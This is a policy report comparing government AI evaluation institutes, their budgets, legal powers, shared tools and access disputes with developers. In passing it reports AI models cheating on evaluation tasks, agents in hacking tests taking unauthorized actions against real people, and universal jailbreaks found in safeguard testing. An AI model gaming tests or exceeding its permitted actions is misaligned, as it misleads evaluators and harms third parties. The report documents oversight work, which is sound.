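In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.2 solved some demanding short tasks but none of the multi-stage attacks, though it often completed an early stage. It also solved none of the open-ended research tasks. Irregular concluded that the model's main weakness was sustaining work over a long attack, and that its technical skill was comparable to that of the American models.

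Two evaluators with separate tasks found the same pattern, but both could be underestimating GLM-5.2. UK AISI made no special effort to adapt its setup to the model, and said this probably made its results slightly too low. If Irregular didn't adapt its setup either, some of the stalling could come from agent software that suits American models better.

The evaluators also reported similar findings on safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten of the Chrome tasks. In those tasks it worked as an agent and nobody stated a harmful purpose. UK AISI reported that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models.

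### American models under several evaluators

Early in 2026, CAISI and UK AISI also tested the same unreleased American model, GPT-5.5, with similar access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and risks, says that the company gave both institutes a version close to the one it would launch and another that refused fewer hacking requests.

CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on hacking puzzles and on a benchmark for finding software flaws, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tested the model by hand. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it. On Irregular's multi-stage attacks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. As with GLM-5.2, the long tests showed a difference that was hard to see in shorter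 ones, but this time the newer model did better.

One success in ten runs is an unreliable measure. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed UK AISI's result for GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network as two in ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, completed it seven times in ten. That difference could still be luck, since by a standard statistical test two equally able models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. Irregular's tests suggest a smaller improvement, as it judged GPT-5.6 Sol on par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger.

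Evaluators disagreed more noticeably about cheating. METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that it didn't consider its own estimate of the model's time horizon reliable. UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of its hacking samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. Both results can be right, because a model may cheat more on one kind of task than on another. A government with only UK AISI's figures might have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

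### Shared software and benchmarks

Separate organizations can still depend on the same tools. In April 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, which anyone can use and modify. Inspect does much of the routine work of an evaluation, such as sending prompts, giving an agent its tools and having another model grade the answers. The institute later added ready-made tests and a toolkit for running agents in isolated environments.

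CAISI used Inspect throughout its assessment of GLM-5.2. It ran its agent tests with Inspect's built-in agent, which passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. It also rebuilt ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's set of Chrome tasks, to run in Inspect.

This sharing makes evaluation capacity harder to lose. A task that one institute writes for Inspect can run at another with little extra work. If UK AISI closed, other evaluators would still have copies of the software, and a new team could start testing without spending months writing its own. But the software doesn't come with UK AISI's private tasks or experienced staff, and someone else would have to maintain it.

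Shared software can also spread errors. Suppose the built-in agent sometimes cut off the output of a tool, so that a model missed the clue it needed. Every evaluator using that agent would score the model too low, and their agreement would make the score look correct. In the earlier calculation, this would increase the share of their misses that have a common cause.

UK AISI found faults of this general kind when it examined 6,390 records of agents at work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and problems with tool use that affected the quality of AISI's tests. Staff can find such problems by reading the records, but comparing scores from two evaluators with the same fault won't reveal them. Open software also helps, because any user can find a fault and correct it for everyone.

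The GLM-5.2 results show no sign of a fault in Inspect. Irregular used its own agent software to test GPT-5.6. If it also did so for GLM-5.2, its similar findings make it less likely that a shared software fault caused the stalling.

Evaluators also rely on the same public benchmarks. CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all report results on ExploitBench, so a badly designed task in it would affect all three sets of results. For its Opus 5 model, Anthropic also adopted CyScenarioBench, the set of multi-stage attacks that Irregular uses. A developer's own result on that benchmark is therefore less independent of Irregular's than it looks.

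Scores from the same benchmark aren't always comparable. OpenAI runs each ExploitBench task five times and gives the model credit for every milestone it reached in any run. CAISI reports the percentage of milestones a model reached and doesn't describe combining runs in this way. If CAISI counted single runs, OpenAI's method would give the same model a higher score.

CAISI's own figures for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench also differ, from 21.4% in its July 17 report to 24% six days later in its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. If both results have the standard error that CAISI gave for the first, the gap is about two standard errors. Chance could just about explain a gap of that size, and a change in the setup could also explain it.

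### Shared dependence on developers

CAISI and UK AISI also rely on the same few companies for versions of closed models with fewer safeguards. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped providing these versions, both institutes could still test Chinese models but would have trouble saying how far those models were behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

An accident at one evaluator can affect other evaluators' access to models. The agents that acted against real people during UK AISI's hacking tests ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Ticong reported that Anthropic then paused some external hacking evaluations. The pause was a sensible precaution, but it could interrupt work at institutes that had done nothing wrong.

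Anthropic later refused to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organizations did get access. British officials worried that the refusal was part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. It left the British public without its own government's assessment of the model, but if CAISI was one of the American organizations with access, having an evaluator in each country meant that at least one government could still test it.

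### Joint tests

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, though they kept some of their methods separate. The o1 report from US AISI (2024), as CAISI was then called, describes the American institute's own method for testing hacking, which was built on the public benchmark Cybench.

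CAISI and UK AISI's July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, combined ExploitBench with UK AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones. Kimi K3 did not reach ExploitBench's most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it in 20 on average. But in one of its ten runs on The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps without human help.

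The institutes could have missed that Kimi K3 can sometimes carry out a whole attack on a small, poorly defended network if they had used only ExploitBench. Testing only on the simulated network, they would have learned little about how far it trails the American models in writing attack software. The two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, also didn't differ on the most serious ExploitBench outcome, which GLM-5.2 never reached, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the lesser milestones and on the simulated network, where it reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

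A joint report covers more than either institute might cover alone in a week, but it is a weaker check than two separate reports. The institutes published one set of conclusions, so readers can't see whether they disagreed at first or how they resolved any disagreement. Separate reports on GLM-5.2 let readers see that the answer depended on the length of the attack.

Other governments have run joint tests mainly to compare methods. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which is behind the shared guidance on automated testing, ran a joint exercise on agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* described it in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and the European Commission also took part, but the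 United States did not. The participants treated the scores as secondary because they wanted to find problems with the tests themselves.

Agents are harder to test consistently than models that only answer questions, because each laboratory has to choose the agent's tools, its token limit and a way to score a long series of actions. Members of the network agreed by February 2026 that evaluators should test complete AI systems as well as models, but UK AISI acknowledged that they hadn't settled how. Testing complete systems matters because their tools and filters can change the result even when the model is the same.

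The network has brought its members' methods closer together. CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and said that the preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts. The network also dropped "safety" from its name there, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Common methods would make it easier to trace a disagreement between two laboratories to the model or the tasks. But some members will need to keep trying other methods, or a mistake in the common ones could go unnoticed.

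### Credits in developers' reports

The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do not credit CAISI, and Transformer took this as a sign that UK AISI had been better at finding weaknesses.

The GPT-5.6 card has four sections on UK AISI's work, covering hacking ability, sabotage of safety research, how easily people can monitor the model, and safeguards. It never mentions CAISI. The most serious finding was that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in every round of safeguard testing, often within hours. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for such weaknesses. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

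Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also has four sections named for UK AISI's work and none named for CAISI's. Transformer's claim about two cards holds up, but the pattern doesn't extend to every system card published in 2026. The GPT-5.5 card from April credits CAISI with testing the model for both hacking and biology.

CAISI may be absent from the later cards because its work was weaker. It has far fewer people than UK AISI, and even the GPT-5.5 card describes CAISI's hacking results in only a few sentences, without scores. UK AISI's results fill several paragraphs of the same card and include scores with margins of error. Unequal access can't easily explain the difference, because OpenAI gave both institutes the same kinds of model. CAISI may have done less testing, or it may have let OpenAI publish fewer of its results.

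Another possible explanation is the pause in CAISI's public reports. The card that credits CAISI came out in April, before officials told the center to pause them. The cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 9) and GPT-5.6 (July 9) came out during the gap in CAISI's public assessments. Nobody has shown that the pause covered results in developers' own reports, but CAISI or the companies could have read it that way.

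CAISI may also have tested Mythos 5 or Fable 5 too late for its results to appear in the card, which Anthropic published at launch. CAISI seems to have run its test only days before the June restrictions. The administration was deciding whether the public could use these models and GPT-5.6, so officials also had a reason to keep CAISI's findings inside the government.

Developers write the cards and choose what to include, so the lack of a credit for an evaluator is weak evidence that its work was poor. The safeguard findings are much stronger evidence that UK AISI's work was good, because OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish them. Cards for models released after CAISI resumed its public assessments in mid-July are a better test of CAISI, because the pause is less likely to explain its absence from them.

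## How other countries' institutes compare

UK AISI has several times as much money and staff as CAISI, but it too can only ask companies for access to their models. The European Union's AI Office can demand access by law, though it has published far fewer test results. France, India and China have no comparable central institute and rely mostly on existing laboratories.

The table compares eleven institutions. A dash means that there is no separate public figure.

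| Institution | Money | Technical staff | Legal basis | Power to obtain models | Main published work | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISI) | $10 million a year (fiscal 2026), plus a loan | — (about 20 to 35 people in all, estimated) | Executive decision | None | Assessments of Chinese models | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| United Kingdom (UK AISI) | £66 million a year (2026), with £120 million more announced in October | Over 100 (2026) | Executive decision | None | Tests of American and Chinese models, research, software | Cabinet Office since July 2026 |
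| European Union (AI Office) | — (about €9 million for outside testers, 2025) | — (over 125 staff of all kinds, 2025) | AI Act (2024) | Can demand information and access | Code of practice and guidelines (2025) | European Commission |
| France | — | — | Executive decision | None of its own | Joint tests with other countries | Four existing bodies |
| India | About ₹205 million over five years for all safety work (2024) | — | Government program | None | Research on bias, deepfakes and auditing | Universities, coordinated by the IT ministry |
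| China | — | — | Association of existing institutions | None of its own | Benchmarks and tests by members | State institutes and universities |
| Japan | — | — | Executive decision | None | Guides to evaluation (2024) | A government IT agency |
| South Korea | — | — | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | None of its own | Research and joint tests | A state research institute |
| Singapore | S$50 million for its host center (2022) | — | Executive decision | None | Tests in several languages | A university |
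| Canada | C$50 million over five years (2024) | — | Executive decision | None | Research projects | The industry ministry |
| Australia | A$29.9 million (2025) | — | Executive decision | None | Too new to judge | The industry ministry |

Only the European and South Korean institutions have a basis in legislation. Ministers could redirect or close most of the others without asking a parliament, so CAISI is not unusual in that respect.

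### Britain's large institute

Britain set up its institute in 2023 under a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept it, and so has Andy Burnham, the current prime minister. By 2026 the AI Security Institute had, by its own account, £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. Its staff have priority access to publicly funded supercomputers that cost more than £1.5 billion, and it can award more than £15 million in research grants.

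The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) says that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. CAISI's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is not directly comparable, because it counts evaluations rather than models. An institute that tested one model four times could report four evaluations or one model.

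UK AISI also covers more subjects than CAISI's official list of tasks. It studies whether AI systems behave as intended, how people could control a system that didn't, and how models might manipulate people. It tests whether models can copy themselves or do AI research without help. Loss of control is the danger for which CAISI has no obvious successor in Washington, so the British work on it is especially valuable to the United States.

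Higher pay doesn't explain much of the difference between the two institutes. In 2025 job advertisements, UK AISI offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and more than half of the top figure was a special allowance added to ordinary civil service pay. At October 2026 exchange rates, £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the standard US federal pay scale. But technical salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so the same pay is more competitive in London. UK AISI also describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", and a specialist may find it easier to join a team of 100 than one of 25.

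UK AISI has close ties to Britain's intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in September 2025, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer reported that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and contributes to regulators' work. Transformer also judged that UK AISI has more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington, although neither has regulatory powers.

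The British AI Security Institute's influence was visible on November 30, 2026, when the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported that the institute had briefed Burnham on the risk of AI systems that improve themselves without human direction, and that he had asked it to publish its letter. The letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), came from the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. In the same period, CAISI had no permanent director, and its officials reported informally to the White House. Both institutions were close to their head of government, but only the British one was publishing its advice under its directors' names.

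Parliament has had less access. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained on September 7 that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had received no confirmation until that week. The delay may only reflect a busy summer, when the institute was changing departments and investigating an accident in its own tests. But because the institute has no statute, it has no duty to report to Parliament unless ministers impose one.

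### Why the press gives different budget ratios

Reporters have described UK AISI's budget as "almost six times" CAISI's, and CAISI's as "about one-eighth" of UK AISI's. Both ratios are defensible, and they differ mainly because the reporters counted different funding as CAISI's.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million. That is 5.9 times the roughly $15 million Transformer counted for CAISI, which included its appropriation and half of its two-year loan. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News counted only the $10 million appropriation, which makes the ratio 8.9. The appropriation is therefore closer to one-ninth of the £66 million than one-eighth, but an older exchange rate or some rounding would account for the difference.

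The ratio also depends on the year. The loan period ended in September, so the higher ratio is probably better for late 2026. If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million that the administration requested, the British budget would be only 3.3 times CAISI's.

But the British budget is also about to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on October 24. Spread over three years, this would add £40 million a year and bring the annual budget to £106 million, or about $142 million, which is 14 times CAISI's appropriation. If the government spent it all in one year, that year's budget would be 25 times CAISI's appropriation.

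Larger British figures are easy to misuse. The Prime Minister's Office said the budget put another £500 million behind "testing frontier AI", AI-powered cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Most of that money has nothing to do with testing models, so it would be misleading to say that Britain spends 67 times CAISI's $10 million on testing.

These ratios exclude the supercomputers, which belong to national programs and aren't in the institute's budget. CAISI rents cloud servers for some of its work, so comparing budgets leaves out a British advantage. But part of the British budget may pay for research that CAISI doesn't attempt, such as developing new ways to make models safer.

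The gap in staff is smaller. UK AISI has 100 technical employees, about three to five times the estimated 20 to 35 people at CAISI. Staff size is probably the better measure of how many models an institute can test properly, because skilled workers' time is scarcer than computing power.

### A new name and a new ministry

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on criminal misuse of AI.

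The new remit included a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defense ministry's research organization. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American group that often criticizes large AI companies, took this as a sign that Britain was turning toward using frontier AI in defense and national security. It warned that weaknesses in such models could themselves endanger national security.

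The institute's work changed less than its new name suggested. In a 2025 letter about the institute, Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute still researches alignment and control, which both address risks from the models themselves. CAISI also dropped "safety" from its name four months later and emphasized security, but its new list of tasks mentions covert behavior only in adversaries' systems.

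A larger disruption came in July 2026, when Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticized the breakup, arguing that such reorganizations take time and energy and that the old department had only just recovered from being set up.

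The institute's leaders were changing too. Henry de Zoete was its director by early September. Jade Leung, who had been its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, left both full-time roles at the end of that month for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time post at Stanford University. Her departure shows one drawback of close links between an institute and a head of government. If one person holds both jobs and leaves, the institute loses a technical leader and direct contact with the prime minister at the same time.

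In about a year, UK AISI got a new director, a new department and a new prime minister, and lost its chief technology officer. CAISI went through similar turnover, but with very different results. The British institute kept publishing and received more funding. Its size helped, since a large team can absorb a few departures more easily. Ministers also supported it throughout.

### What Britain still can't demand

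UK AISI has no power to make a company hand over a model. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government still had to deliver on this promise. In September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In November the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help.

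The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 without explaining why. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. In a statement reproduced in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier.

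A second problem followed within weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

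A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But Britain tested GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the policy is only that Americans test first. Even that policy can keep an ally from testing a model before its release, because a company may plan to release it as soon as the American review ends.

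The White House had a reasonable argument for the delay. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model very good at finding software flaws can find them in government networks. But British systems may have the same flaws, and British officials would want to start looking for them just as early.

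The administration reversed its position in October. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) adds that Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change. Narayan credited a summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but cautioned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

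Observers drew different lessons from the September refusals. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, wrote that any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". He expected the US government to treat its lead in AI as a security asset and to resist tests that looked like foreign control. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considered the refusals a loss for safety in general because UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system and called for mandatory independent testing.

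The October reversal counts against at least the strongest form of McBride's prediction, but it was a political concession that another White House official could withdraw. Newton-Rex's remedy would help only partly, because a British law could punish a company for selling an untested model in Britain but couldn't make the US government allow the model's export.

### One institute, one set of risks

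Britain's institute is much larger than CAISI, but Britain concentrates its public testing expertise in one institute about as much as the United States does. The National Cyber Security Centre could take over some hacking tests, and the defense laboratory knows a great deal about chemical and biological weapons. Neither has published a broad program of model evaluation or is known to work on loss of control.

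Before the accident in its hacking tests, UK AISI had turned off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models, so that it could measure the models' full ability. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access, without explicitly telling them what they were not allowed to do there. After it detected the agents' unauthorized actions, it ended the running tests and isolated the affected systems. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that all users lost access to the models later the same day.

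Stopping was the right decision, but a country with one large institute has much less testing until that institute is ready to resume, and the larger the institute, the more work stops. Although extra staff protect it well against resignations, they hardly help when an accident makes the whole institute pause.

The new British spending may spread some of the expertise beyond UK AISI. The October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The government gave neither the job of evaluating new models, but both will need people who know how to use them, and some of those people could help in an emergency. The lab and the center will also compete with UK AISI for specialists.

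The Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, three times UK AISI's annual budget. The British government may be less willing to offend either company if it wants the credits to continue, even though they don't go to UK AISI, which tests the companies' models. This commercial interest is similar to the one that affects CAISI inside the Commerce Department.

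### The European Union's legal powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024. The office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the language models that CAISI and UK AISI test. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The developer must also evaluate the model, protect it from theft, try to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

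Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, Article 92 lets the Commission conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, especially when an official panel of independent scientists has raised an alert. The developer then has to provide access through its software interface or by other technical means, which can include access to the source code.

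If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the sale of the model or have it withdrawn. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

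Unlike the EU's AI Office, CAISI and UK AISI can't compel companies to cooperate. A company that refuses them loses some goodwill and perhaps some useful advice on its safeguards. But the AI Office's power has an important gap before release, because the EU AI Act covers models on the EU market and doesn't require official approval before they are released. Developers that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice promised to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time it goes on sale, but a report is no substitute for testing the model. A model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the rules. UK AISI has weaker rights, but when companies cooperate, it can find a jailbreak early enough for them to fix it.

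The AI Office also has to build the skills to use its powers. It had more than 125 employees in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI research, so the number who can run a difficult evaluation is much smaller. In 2025 the Commission offered outside organizations contracts worth about €9 million to help with testing. The work covered weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, among other subjects, and included software for evaluating agents.

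Contractors are in one respect more useful to the AI Office than to CAISI, because Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A developer therefore can't object that it agreed to share the model only with government staff. But many of these contractors also work for the developers, so the office needs its own experts to check their work.

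The Commission's powers are four months old, and there is little public evidence yet of how it will use them. Other European bodies have had to negotiate for access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks with Anthropic, which had by then released Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and doesn't have its powers under the Act, so the delay doesn't show that those powers have failed.

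Washington can also limit what European law achieves. When the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the Commission was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens. One critic it quoted objected that the controls kept foreign governments from using the models just when allies were supposed to use them for cyber defense. The Commission can't restrict sales of a model that US law already keeps off the European market.

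The EU AI Office's powers are harder to remove than those of the American or British institutes. The European Parliament and member states' governments would have to change the law, while a British minister or an American commerce secretary can rewrite an institute's mandate alone. The Commission can still choose not to enforce the AI Act. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and the Commission also negotiates with the US government on trade and security, so a dispute over either could affect how firmly it treats an American developer.

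### France, India and China use existing laboratories

France announced its national institute, INESIA, in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that helps regulators with digital technology. The secretariat for defense and national security, which reports to the prime minister, coordinates the work with part of the economy ministry.

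The French design makes good use of scarce specialists, because the cybersecurity agency already knows how attackers work and the measurement laboratory how to run a fair test. If one of the four members loses money or staff, the other three carry on, but none of them could simply take its place because each does a different job. Each member also has older duties that may come first when it is busy.

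India announced its institute in the same month and designed it as a hub with branches at universities and research organizations. The safety part of its national AI program had a budget of about ₹205 million (roughly $2.5 million) over five years, or 0.2% of the whole program. The first projects covered topics such as bias, deepfake detection and making a model forget some of what it learned. India has good reasons for these choices, since a model that works well in English may fail users of many Indian languages. But the institute could not take over advanced tests for weapons risks without far more money and different staff.

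China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025. It links universities, state research institutes and government-backed laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association represents China in discussions with foreign institutes, while its members do the research.

Unlike the American and British institutes, Chinese regulators can delay a product. A company usually has to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. The technical standard for this process, published in 2024, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Many of the risks concern political content, discrimination and privacy. A model could pass such a test and still be able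 to carry out a serious cyberattack, so China's power over releases doesn't necessarily give it better knowledge of dangerous abilities.

A list of member bodies shows only whom a government could ask for help. An outsider also needs to know how many people at each laboratory test models, who can order a test and what happens to the result, but none of the three countries publishes enough to answer those questions.

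### Five smaller institutes

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. Several ministries help direct the institute, which helps them learn from the same experts but may slow decisions. The institute published guides to safety evaluation and adversarial testing in its first year. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no penalties for refusing.

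South Korea placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory, in November 2024. The institute has a stronger legal position than most because the AI Basic Act provides for it. The act also requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks, but its largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a large developer.

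Singapore's institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which received S$50 million in 2022 for work on trustworthy technology in general. Singapore has been most active in testing how models behave in different languages. This fills a gap, because safeguards that a company tests mainly in English may be weaker in Malay or Telugu.

In 2024, Canada's government gave its institute, also abbreviated CAISI, C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. It runs much of the institute's work through research grants and the National Research Council. The grants build knowledge at universities that would survive the institute's closure, but academics with grants can't easily drop their projects to test a new model in two weeks.

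Australia announced the newest of the five institutes in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding and a planned start in early 2026. It is meant to advise ministers and existing regulators on new AI capabilities and risks. The regulators, not the institute, have the power to act against companies.

### The international network

In 2024, ten governments agreed to form a network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. India and China were not among them. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although some members, such as the EU's AI Office and the Kenyan government, didn't fit that description well.

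The network took the name NAAIMES in December 2025, after the institutes in London and Washington had changed theirs. The new name describes the network's joint tests and shared guidance more accurately than the old one. It also made membership easier to defend in an American administration that disliked the word "safety".

The network has no authority over developers or its own members, so it can't order a test. A member with access to an unreleased model usually can't share it with another member without the developer's consent. If CAISI closed, the network would keep some of CAISI's methods but would not inherit its access to models.

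Britain coordinates the network, and its role may soon grow. In November, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to reach an agreement on AI. Smaller countries could gain a good deal from British help, but they would also become more dependent on one institution. If Britain cut the institute's funding or a Californian AI company refused it access, several governments could be left without results at once.

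### Could an ally stand in for CAISI?

UK AISI could take over more of CAISI's public work than any other foreign institute. It already tests Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download without the US government's permission. If CAISI stopped publishing, American companies could still learn from UK AISI how dangerous a new Chinese model was and how well it resisted misuse. Britain's defense laboratory could also help fill the gap in chemical and biological testing.

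In September, a request from one White House office was enough to threaten British access to closed American models. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, was also among the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports in June. A single group of officials can therefore interrupt the work of both institutes, by instructing CAISI directly and by asking American companies not to share their models abroad.

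If each institute had a 10% chance in any year of being unable to test new American models or publish the results, and the causes were independent, both would fail in 1% of years. If half of each institute's failures came from decisions in Washington that affected both, both would fail in about 5% of years.

Still, British ministers could lobby Washington in public and in private, which the staff of CAISI, a center inside the Commerce Department, could hardly have done. The administration changed its mind within weeks. An ally's institute is a weak guarantee of access, but it gives somebody outside the American government a reason to press for that access.

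Secrecy also limits what other countries' institutes can do, because the hacking benchmarks under the June order are classified. Britain is better placed to help than most allies, because GCHQ and the NSA have shared signals intelligence for decades and a 1958 treaty lets Britain and the United States exchange secrets about nuclear weapons. Canada and Australia also share signals intelligence with the United States, but they don't exchange nuclear secrets with it on the same terms. Japan, South Korea and the EU institutions have weaker arrangements. Even in Britain, the people who test AI models may not receive the secrets that agencies are allowed to exchange.

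The two governments also want different things from a test. UK AISI has no particular reason to examine whether an AI system is suitable for an American agency to buy, or how widely American companies use Chinese models. It would look first for threats to British networks. If it found a serious flaw in an American model that also put British systems at risk, the British government might want to repair its own systems before telling everyone else, as the US government did in September.

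National interest could also bias the findings. British ministers want OpenAI and Anthropic to invest in the country, but they also want to reduce its dependence on American technology. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. These motives conflict, and nobody has shown that they have changed a British result. Even so, an American official would find it hard to restrict an American company's product mainly on the basis of a foreign government's findings.

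For the same reason, the other institutes can fill particular gaps more easily than replace CAISI. Singapore can test safeguards in languages that Americans neglect, and the AI Office may eventually obtain information that companies don't volunteer to anyone. But the United States would still need its own people to judge those findings.

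## Proposals to make federal testing capacity harder to lose

No law requires the government to keep CAISI, so a commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. During 2026, lawmakers and research groups proposed ways to protect the center from closure, underfunding and political interference, and to make the country less dependent on it. Most of the proposals would help with one of these problems but do little about the others.

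### Writing the center into law

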